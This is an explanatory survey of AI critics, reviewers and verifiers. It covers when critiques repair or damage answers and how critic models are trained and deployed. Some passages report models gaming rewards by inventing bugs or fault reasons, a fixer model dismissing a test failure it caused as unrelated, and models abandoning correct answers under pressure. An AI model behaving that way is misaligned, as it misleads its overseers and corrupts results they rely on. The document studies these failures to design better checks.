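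The Gemini reviewer's 18 false rejections did little damage only because the generator kept its correct answer after 15 of them. If the generator had switched to a wrong answer after all 18, accuracy would have fallen from 52% to 43% (52 + 9 − 18).

Tanveer attributes the 15 unchanged answers to "revision inertia", a general reluctance to change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the generator changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the same reviewer rejected (78%) but only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). Perhaps reworking a problem it had already solved usually led it back to the same answer. The 43% figure, which assumes full compliance, is therefore a worst case, and Tanveer doesn't present it as a forecast.

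Tanveer also stresses that all three right answers the generator changed became wrong, but they had to, since each problem had only one right number. In one problem, the generator had correctly answered 17. The reviewer brought up a theorem about nine points on a circle and insisted that 17 sets of three points could not give 17 distinct circles. The generator then changed its answer to 7.

Llama's reviews changed no answers. It rejected two wrong answers, but the generator kept both. On another problem, it endorsed the answer 6 by fluently restating the solution, although the right answer was 133. Its reviews roughly doubled the tokens used per problem, from 668 to 1,353. The other two reviewers used more tokens, about 25,600 extra per additional right answer for Gemini and 23,700 for gpt-oss-20b.

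The good result for gpt-oss-20b should be read cautiously. A rate limit left 16 of its 100 reviews empty, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. This can only have lowered the detection rate, as Tanveer notes, but it may also have hidden false rejections. The model also differs from Gemini in training and ability, so the experiment can't show which difference made it a better reviewer. And a single harmless false rejection gives almost no evidence about *h*. If it had spoiled the answer, the break-even point would be about 93%, so even this careful reviewer could make a very accurate generator worse. For the Gemini reviewer, the break-even point is about 76%.

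### When the revision is wrong too

More than half of the wrong answers that the Gemini reviewer caught became different wrong answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, looked for this pattern in 14 cohorts, each a combination of a model, a test and a method (either debate among copies of the model or a single model reviewing its own answer). They counted every changed answer as a detection. Between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong, depending on the cohort. They concluded that these systems often notice errors but usually fail to correct them.

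This conclusion depends on nearly all the changed answers being originally wrong. The paper states that fewer than 2% of changes replaced a correct answer, but its accuracy figures contradict this. In one cohort, debate lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics from 42% to 33%. About 6% of the changes produced a correct answer, so if fewer than 2% had replaced one, accuracy would have risen.

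The same model also lost 10 points when it reviewed its own answers. It made 159 changes, of which 18 produced a right answer. The paper's counts imply about 300 answers, so a 10-point fall is a net loss of about 30. Around 48 right answers must then have become wrong, which is 30% of the changes. Some of the loss may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, but the paper reports that these were below 6%.

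In another cohort the correction reverses the paper's conclusion. GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions and changed 21.7% of them. About a third of the changes, or 7.4% of all answers, went from wrong to right. Accuracy still fell by 2 points, so about 9.4% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. The remaining changes, roughly 4.9% of all answers, replaced one wrong answer with another. GPT-4.1 was therefore right about 60% of the time when it changed a wrong answer, and its main problem was changing answers that were already right.

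The 53–94% range is a useful warning about changed answers in general, but it combines damage with miscorrection, so it is not a substitute for 1 − *g*. Most of the models were also older and ran without extended reasoning.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* isolates repair better by giving the model perfect detection. The experimenters told five models whether each first answer was correct, without revealing the right one, so *r* was 1 and *f* was 0. Accuracy gains over ordinary self-reflection ranged from only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. The gains were limited because a model that knows its answer is wrong may still be unable to find the right one.

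### Critique uptake

An objection can repair an answer only if the reviser acts on it. Critique uptake is how often an objection changes the final answer. The repair rate *g* is the uptake of correct objections multiplied by the share of the resulting changes that are right. For a question with only one right answer, *h* is the uptake of wrong objections. A reviser that follows every objection gains the most accuracy from a precise critic but also loses the most from a careless one.

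*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which Tanveer builds on, compared two systems on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the hierarchical system, a planner broke down the problem, an executor solved it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In the other system, which is related to debate, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

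| | Hierarchical | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of objections | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Uptake of correct objections | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The hierarchical system had the more precise critic but the lower accuracy. In one case its reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the system submitted the old one. The system's low uptake of objections also protected right answers when the objections were false.

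Uptake doesn't account for the whole gap in repairs. When the first answer was wrong, the hierarchical system ignored the available critique in 48.8% of cases, tried and failed in 40.2%, and succeeded in 11.0%. For the peers, the figures were 26.2%, 48.1% and 25.7%. The peers therefore tried more often and succeeded in a larger share of their attempts (35%, compared with 21%). They also used about 54% more tokens, and the two designs differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of uptake.

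Yang and colleagues also tried to raise uptake within the hierarchical system, which originally had 33.6% uptake and 85.2% final accuracy. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique lowered uptake to 17.5% and accuracy to 82.5%, apparently because the executor could write the acknowledgement without changing the answer. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, which they interpret as better follow-through. However, uptake was 22.7%, higher than with required acknowledgement but lower than in the original system, so it can't explain the slight accuracy gain over the original.

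A smaller replication with Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the same split between precision and uptake, although the overall ranking of the systems changed. Evaluations of a critic inside a larger system should therefore measure uptake separately for correct and incorrect objections, because a combined figure would not show whether the reviser follows the correct ones.

### A bare challenge or a specific one

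The wording of an objection also affects whether a model acts on it. Users who just ask "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a right answer, and a critic might do the same. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, compared this challenge with a specific critique of the model's reasoning, using yes-or-no questions about whether a causal claim was valid. A specific critique might point out a confounder, a third factor that could produce the apparent effect, like the December season in the bakery plan.

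The false-flip test challenged six models on 20 correct answers each. GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of them after the bare challenge and 8% after the specific critique. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 5% and 0.5%, and the other four models abandoned none either way. But with 20 answers per model, every rate must be a multiple of 5%. Since 8% and 0.5% are not possible results, the test is weak evidence at best.

A later experiment used about 49 right answers for each type of challenge. For GPT-4 Turbo, it also included the 170 questions out of 1,360 that the model had got wrong. GPT-4o wrote the specific critiques without access to the correct answers. The last column below applies the accuracy formula to a system that challenges every answer, so *r* and *f* are both 1. Without challenges, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy is 87.5%.

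| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 89% |
| Told it was incorrect, no reason | 81.8% | 30.6% | 71% |
| Specific critique, no verdict | 55.9% | 0% | 94% |
| Specific critique and told it was incorrect | 84.7% | 10.2% | 89% |

Telling the model that it was wrong made it change many more answers, both right and wrong. That verdict is worth including if the critic is nearly always right when it objects, but a critic that often objects to sound work would do better to give only its reason. The content of the reason also mattered, since critiques of similar length with no causal content repaired only 34.5% of wrong answers.

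The specific critique's lead over "Are you sure?" is less secure than it appears in the table. A result of 0 out of 49 is compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 6%, and a rate that high would eliminate the lead. The benchmark also favours this kind of critique, because its questions are built so that the tempting causal conclusion is wrong. A critic that looks for causal flaws will tend to push the model towards the right answer on these questions, but it might do more damage when a causal claim is sound. Any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer also repairs it, so repair rates would probably be lower on open-ended questions.

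GPT-5.2 also abandoned about 30% of its correct answers when told, without a reason, that they were wrong, and none after a specific critique that gave no verdict. It also abandoned none when asked "Are you sure?", unlike in the smaller test. Its error rate on the benchmark rose from 3.7% to about 99% between the two experiments, so its figures deserve little weight.

### Fixers that change too much

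A reviser working on code can fix the reported fault and break something else in the same edit, whereas in mathematics it replaces one answer with another. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote a change to a program, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, addressed the comments. Each agent worked in a separate environment, on tasks from real software projects.

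In one case, Claude Opus correctly repaired the way a web browser read colour values. The reviewer requested only more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. Sonnet ran the tests but dismissed the failure as unrelated to the changes. The reviewer's comment was reasonable, so a more precise critic would not have prevented this damage.

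Longer comments made such overreach worse. Sonnet changed 19 lines on average when given a short summary of the review and 46 when given the reviewer's full reasoning. Opus changed 9 lines with the summary and 11 with the full reasoning. On one task, Sonnet responded to the summary with a four-line fix that left the score at 16 of 17 tests. Given the full reasoning, it altered 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8. A detailed critique can help a reviser find the fault, but it also seems to give a weaker model enough material to attempt a redesign.

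Imbue then told the fixer to address an issue only when confident that the fix was correct. This and similar wordings reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated the worst failures, but had little effect on Opus. A fixer allowed to skip issues may leave real faults in place, so a person should review what it skips.

These failures were uncommon. On 15 tasks where the first agent's code already passed every test, the reviewer raised issues in 8, and the fixer broke the code in one. The average score across the main experiment didn't change significantly. Some reviews led to real repairs, and others to improvements the tests didn't measure.

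Damage was much more common when Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked models to keep fixing a program until they found no more bugs. The study tested two small models on 800 C++ programs written for programming contests. The models saw only the current version of the code, not the contest problem, the tests or earlier versions.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time, it repaired an average of 2.3% of faulty programs per round and damaged 29.3% of correct ones. At those rates, a round would help only if fewer than about 7% of the programs were already correct. When the model rewrote the whole file, it repaired 10.1% and damaged 16.5%, raising the break-even point to about 38%. Both results are from runs without random sampling. With sampling, whole-file rewrites were far less likely to change whether a program worked, but damage was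 still more common than repair.

Some runs never ended. In one, the model kept switching between two versions of a line that differed by 1, reporting each as a bug. Showing the model its earlier edits might have stopped this.

The one-edit results are surprising because a small change seems safer than a rewrite. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the file lets the model keep the logic consistent, whereas a single edit often requires matching changes elsewhere. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.1 and two smaller GPT-5 models. When fixing contest programs, the models changed more lines than people did and sometimes replaced the whole solution. They also solved more problems from scratch than by patching a faulty attempt, even when the attempt needed only a small fix. Starting again may be sensible for a short contest program, but it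 is risky in a large project where other code depends on the details.

These experiments are at opposite extremes. Imbue's agents could inspect the project and run its existing tests, while the small models had to guess what each program was for. The small models' damage rates are therefore a poor guide to how a capable agent would perform with a clear specification, but they show what can happen when a loop has no outside evidence for deciding when to stop.

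### Keeping repairs and preventing damage

The most direct safeguard for code is to run the tests on both the original and the proposed fix, and to reject any fix that fails a test the original passed. A program should enforce this rule, since Imbue's fixer continued even when shown the failing test. The rule lowers *h* without requiring a better critic, but it protects only what the tests cover. Jin and Chen's similar filter worked so well partly because their tests were close to an answer key.

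A broader use of the same idea is to keep the original answer as a candidate and replace it only if the revision does better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) applies this in DRAGO, a system that translates word problems into formal specifications that a solver can run. A fixed set of programmed checks looks for errors, such as contradictory premises or a goal that no plan could reach. A language model then proposes a repair, which DRAGO keeps only if the new version runs and the checks find fewer errors than before.

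DRAGO damaged 1.3% of correct specifications, compared with 11.8% when a language model supplied the critique and the system accepted its rewrites. DRAGO's average accuracy was also 8.7 points higher.

On logic problems, DRAGO's checks objected to 42.6% of correct specifications, so the false rejection rate, *f*, was high. The damage rate was still low because DRAGO's acceptance rule blocked 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have broken a right answer, which made *h* very low.

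An acceptance rule alone can't make up for a poor critic, because it blocks bad changes but doesn't produce good ones. Adding DRAGO's rule to the language model's critiques raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. Keeping the rule but replacing those critiques with programmed checks added another 7.1 points.

When no test exists, the reviser can require the critic to supply a checkable counterexample, such as an input that makes a program fail. The reviewer that rejected the correct answer of 17 would have had to name two sets of three points that lie on the same circle. For the bakery, last year's November and December sales would show whether the objection is right. Wrong objections are much harder to support this way, so the requirement lowers *f* before the reviser changes anything.

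The same requirement can lower the detection rate, because some real faults are hard to demonstrate. DRAGO mainly misses specifications that leave out part of the problem but still run without an error. In such cases the critic can quote the missing requirement from the original request, and a reviser can check, without running anything, whether the answer deals with it.

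## Training models to criticise

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models with a prompt. A developer can also train a model to criticise by having it write many critiques, scoring them, and making critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. The hard part is choosing what to score. If every objection earned a point, the critic would raise the December problem in the bakery plan, but it would also bring up sales tax, the weather and the font, whether or not they mattered. It would learn to approve everything if the scoring only penalised wrong objections.

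### CriticGPT

Much of the later work builds on OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024. It was a version of GPT-4, so its scores are out of date, but its training method is still a useful starting point.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and write the comment a good reviewer would make about each bug. To make the bugs harder to find, contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the code they had altered, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own comments. The team used these rankings for RLHF, with a reward model that scored critiques.

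The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable. To rank critiques of ordinary code, contractors had to work out whether each claim was true and whether every critique had missed something. They often disagreed about which of two such critiques was better, but agreed much more often when they knew of a specific bug in the code. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs.

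After training, a search procedure controlled how much the critic reported. It forced the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, sampled four versions, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and forced each to continue with another passage. Four rounds of this produced 28 candidate critiques. The search returned the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of highlighted passages,

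where λ is the length modifier. Suppose one critique highlights two passages and scores 3.0, and another highlights four and scores 2.6. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 3.0, so the search returns the short critique. If λ is 0.3, they are 3.6 and 3.8, and it returns the long one.

Raising λ therefore catches more bugs but also produces more invented ones. The reward model limits the padding, because a weak comment lowers the first term. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five highlighted passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, and an experiment to find out would have been too expensive.

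### What CriticGPT achieved

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The paper's summary gives the first figure and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the second, so "63%" can refer to either comparison.

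Raters preferred the models' critiques of code with planted bugs more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the library the code used. The reviewers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, so the result doesn't show that CriticGPT was better than the best engineers.

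In human-critic teams, reviewers received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of people working alone 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's.

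The critic also had some success outside code. It reviewed ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it objected, a person who read the objection found a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers, though some of that gap may come from critiques persuading the raters.

In one experiment, the critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run either solution. An early version of the critic usually could not find the bug in the incorrect solution.

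### Why planted bugs can mislead

A critic trained on planted bugs learns to look for the kinds of bugs people tend to plant. Before the team added the search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. At that stage, its critiques of natural bugs were less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's, although it had also become more cautious in general and had received less training.

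OpenAI's planted bugs were harder for people to catch than its natural ones, whereas Mahmud's artificial hardware bugs were easier for models to catch than real ones. These results are compatible because OpenAI's contractors had made sure that a critic sometimes missed the bugs they planted, and somebody had already caught all the natural bugs in OpenAI's set. A test set of natural bugs that everyone missed would be more informative than either set, but nobody can assemble one without a better way of finding bugs.

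A planted bug also gives raters only one known fault to check a critique against. If the critique reports another, they still have to decide whether it is real, and they may rank a plausible invention highly. McAleese and colleagues reduced the rate of invented bugs below ChatGPT's but still considered it quite high.

### Rewarding a better revision

A developer can avoid ranking critiques by rewarding the critic when its advice leads to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025) describes one such system, CTRL, in which a generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

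The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and training compares each reward *R* with the others in its group:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques and only the first leads to a program that passes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first critique has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four revisions fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns nothing from that program.

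On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the generator (Qwen2.5-Coder) solved 7.88% without criticism. One round with the trained critic raised this to 11.76%, and five rounds raised it to 16.24%. The paper gives repairs and damage as shares of all programs. Dividing repairs by the share of programs that were initially wrong gives *rg* in the earlier accuracy formula, and dividing damage by the share that were initially right gives *fh*. These two products determine the break-even point.

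| Critic, one round | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs damaged | Final accuracy | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.5% | 23% | 8.36% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26% | 10.67% | 17% |
| CTRL | 5.1% | 11% | 11.76% | 32% |

CTRL repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o but damaged fewer than half as many, which accounts for its advantage. On these problems, even the trained critic would lower the accuracy of a generator that was right more than about a third of the time. The rates were better on the easier MBPP+ problems, where the generator started at 77.8% accuracy. There the critic repaired about 11% of wrong programs and damaged about 2% of right ones, raising accuracy by one percentage point.

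Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. This training made it better at telling passing programs from failing ones, but revisions based on its comments were no more accurate than those based on the untrained model's. Recognising a faulty program and giving advice that fixes it seem to be partly separate skills.

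The critic gets the same reward whether its advice was good or the generator's second attempt was lucky. It could earn the reward by inventing a bug, telling the generator to start again, or writing out the solution. CTRL's revisions kept less of the original code than revisions from self-critique (average similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.48), which could reflect either deeper repairs or fresh attempts. A correct objection also goes unrewarded if the generator can't act on it. Advice tuned to one generator may suit another less well. CTRL's critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, but on a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the untrained Qwen critic helped GPT-4o more.

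Two 2026 systems refine this reward. *ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on whether the answer was right before and after the critique, so that keeping a right answer and repairing a wrong one count separately. It mainly trains the response to criticism, so it works on the reviser's half of the problem. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) deals with tasks that have no tests, and compares three rewards, each from a judge model:

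- The first scores the critique by itself on six criteria, such as whether it is specific and faithful. A critique can do well here and still be useless to the reviser.
- The second scores only whether the revision improved, and the judge never sees the critique. Like CTRL's reward, it can pay for luck.
- The third scores the critique and the revision together, asking whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision fixed that weakness.

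The third reward closes the most obvious loopholes, but it relies on the judge to recognise a real weakness.

### Training against an error-maker

Planting errors by hand is slow, and a critic soon learns to catch the ones it has seen. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model instead of human contractors to plant the errors. This error-maker takes a correct step from a mathematics solution and rewrites it with a mistake, and the critic then judges the step. If the critic catches the mistake, it scores +1 and the error-maker −1. If it misses, the scores reverse. The critic also judges unaltered correct steps and loses points for rejecting them, so it can't score well by rejecting everything.

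The error-maker could get credit for fooling the critic by making a harmless change that the critic rightly accepts. To check for this, a third model finishes the solution several times from each version of the step. The change counts as an error only if this solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Without a penalty for changes that failed this test, 12.1% of changes passed it after one round of training, compared with 25.4% with the penalty.

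On ProcessBench, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. On a second set of human-labelled steps, it caught more of the incorrect steps (76.9%, up from 74.2%) and wrongly rejected fewer of the correct ones (25.2%, down from 32.2%), so the improvement was not just extra strictness. Its d′, which measures how well it separates correct from incorrect steps, rose from about 1.1 to 1.4.

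The game helped only when the two sides were fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the error-maker beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Matching the error-maker against the previous critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, gave the final accuracy of 77.7%.

The solver test also limits what the critic learns, because it excludes any mistake from which the solver sometimes recovers, even if the mistake makes a proof invalid. The errors used in training are also deliberate, so they may differ from those a model makes by accident. On long solutions from reasoning models, the final critic detected only 52.8% of the wrong steps.

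### Checking that the faults exist

A critic that gives a verdict and reasons can earn a reward for the verdict while inventing the reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in their own verifier. It reads a proof, lists the faults and gives a score *s*′: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first the reward compared this score with an expert's score *s*:

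*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier could get full marks by also scoring it 0, even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the stated faults exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

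where *R*_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its fourth step. A verifier that gives it 0 and describes the gap earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in the second step earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, whereas the old reward would have been 1.

The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The reward also gives the verifier little incentive to look for a second fatal flaw, because one real one is enough to justify a score of 0. A report may therefore be incomplete, and the reviser may not receive the missing criticism until the next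 round.

Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new training proofs. If enough reports described a fault and the meta-verifier confirmed it, the proof got a low score. If no report described a genuine fault, the proof got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labelling entirely. The danger is that a proof with a flaw too subtle for any report to mention gets labelled as sound and used for training. The team checked the labels against experts' judgments and said they agreed well, but gave no figure.

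The verifier also supplied the reward for training a proof generator. With a long search, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

*EnGRICH* (2026) applies a similar idea outside mathematics. It extracts criteria from human critiques and trains a second model to check a judge's reasoning against them. It reports consistent gains across seven benchmarks.

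### Trained proof verifiers in 2026

The strongest direct evidence that training improves a critic comes from university-level mathematics. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs and had experts find the errors. Frontier models not trained as critics missed many errors. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'.

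The team then trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on about 2,000 expert reviews, adding one component at a time. The table shows results on 94 proofs kept out of training. The last column gives d′, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Verifier | Detection | False rejection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.0 |
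| … plus more difficult proofs, mostly invalid | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.0 |
| … plus repaired proofs as valid examples | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 |
| … plus eight checks that must all accept | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 at highest effort, for comparison | 80.0% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Rewarding sound reasons also improved the verdicts, though a gain of five points here amounts to a handful of proofs. Adding difficult, mostly invalid proofs only made the verifier stricter. The largest improvement came from adding about 1,200 valid examples, which models produced by repairing flawed proofs according to the experts' corrections. This more than halved false rejections, with little loss in detection.

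The eight checks helped less than eight independent ones would have, because repeated checks by one model tend to miss the same errors. A single check accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If the checks were independent, all eight would almost never accept the same invalid proof, but they did so 15% of the time.

The trained verifier scored 82.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the paper's summary measure, which combines acceptance of valid proofs with rejection of invalid ones. The verifier may have had an advantage on these proofs, since its training data could include other attempts at the same problems.

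Expert reviews are expensive, so Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, got their labels from Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A Claude model wrote each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. The team labelled the first step that failed and everything after it as incorrect, and used a second model to screen out failures caused only by Lean syntax. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The model made every error while trying to write a correct proof, which avoids the main weakness of planted bugs.

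The verifier sees only the prose. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

0.7 × *R*_c × *R*_i + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right,

where *R*_c is the share of correct steps that it accepts and *R*_i the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Multiplying the two shares stops the verifier from earning the first term by giving every step the same label. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier rejects only the sixth, it earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Rejecting all six would earn only 0.3. The reward does not check the verifier's reasons, so the loophole that Shao and colleagues closed is still open here.

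After training, a small 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% when trained instead on human labels from an older dataset, and Claude Opus 5 reached 80.3% without special training. The small model trailed frontier models by much more on human-graded proofs for olympiad-level problems, averaging 66.4% across sound and flawed proofs, while four commercial models scored 81–85%.

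Some of its success on the first test may come from learning the quirks of the labels. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class sound. Most of these were probably correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. In one run, all four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 test proofs, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the labels are wrong.

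A verifier's mistakes matter more when a search keeps only the proofs it rates highest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and used a model verifier to choose its proofs. The official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks that year, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Nemotron's search verifier had estimated about 32 points, as had a second model verifier that played no part in the search, and the paper attributes the error to a shared blind spot. The two-point gap is small, but a team that relied on the verifiers' agreement would have had no warning of it.

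### Code reviewers in daily use

A verifier inside a training run can raise many false alarms, because no person has to read them. OpenAI's reviewer for finished code puts precision first, as described earlier, and the cost formula from Trębacz and colleagues shows why the two jobs differ. A comment is worth posting when

P(correct) > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*),

where *S* is the cost saved by catching a fault, *V* the cost of checking the comment and *F* the cost of a false alarm. With the earlier figures of 60, 10 and 20 minutes, the threshold is 30/80, or 37.5%. If a machine handles the comment, and checking costs the equivalent of 1 minute and a false alarm 5, the threshold drops to 6/65, or about 9%.

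Trębacz and colleagues train the deployed reviewer separately from the checks that reward their code generator. Those checks can use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intent. A single verifier used for both training and review could fail at both. For example, a generator trained to satisfy it might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

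Developers can adjust the reviewer with written guidelines, from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. As with CriticGPT's length modifier, reporting more means fewer missed bugs but more false alarms. Letting the reviewer read the whole repository and run code reduced both. CriticGPT could do neither, and OpenAI considered it unsuitable for deployment.

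The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex changes, so OpenAI watches for signs that it has learned to get around its own checks. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far. But when the team reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its detection of known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

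Anthropic introduced a more expensive reviewer in March 2026. Several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. According to Anthropic's documentation, a further step checks each suspected fault against how the code behaves, so the system can search widely at first and still post few false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The share of the company's own code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found issues, with an average of 7.5.

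Anthropic also reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because people may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. If engineers marked only one wrong finding in twenty, a reviewer with a precision of 80% would have just 1% of its findings marked as incorrect. OpenAI's rate of code changes is also only a rough measure of precision, so comparing the two numbers can't show which reviewer is more precise.

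Neither company's account gives a detection rate for bugs that people had not already found. The closest evidence is OpenAI's observation, without figures, that fewer of its accepted changes have needed bug fixes afterwards.

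## Judges and debates: deciding between an answer and its critic

When a critic objects to the bakery's December plan and the generator defends it, the judge has to decide which of them is right. For this, the judge needs different information than it would to score a single draft or choose between two.

### Three forms of judging

A judge scoring a single answer has no other answer to compare it with, so it needs a standard. Different judges apply very different standards. In *K-Bench* (2026), which scores AI agents' work on real scientific requests, the strictest of the three judges gave scores below the acceptable line 61.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the most lenient.

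A judge comparing two answers only has to say which is better. This is usually easier than scoring a single answer, but it requires a second answer, and the winner may still be bad. The work also grows quickly with the number of systems. Ranking 14 systems takes 14 judgments per question if each answer is scored, but 91 if every pair is compared.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured how much comparison helps judges. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, which typically changed only 2% of the text. On 1,000 pairs, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored the two designs separately than when it saw them side by side. The best model, Claude Opus 5, gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice there is usually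 only one proposal to assess, so comparison tests overstate how well judges would perform.

A judge ruling on a disputed objection needs the work, the objection, the reply and some way to check the point at issue. For example, a judge without last year's sales figures can't tell whether the bakeries' sales rise every December, so it can only pick the more convincing speaker.

A trustworthy reference answer helps with all three tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it solved each problem separately before grading and used its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

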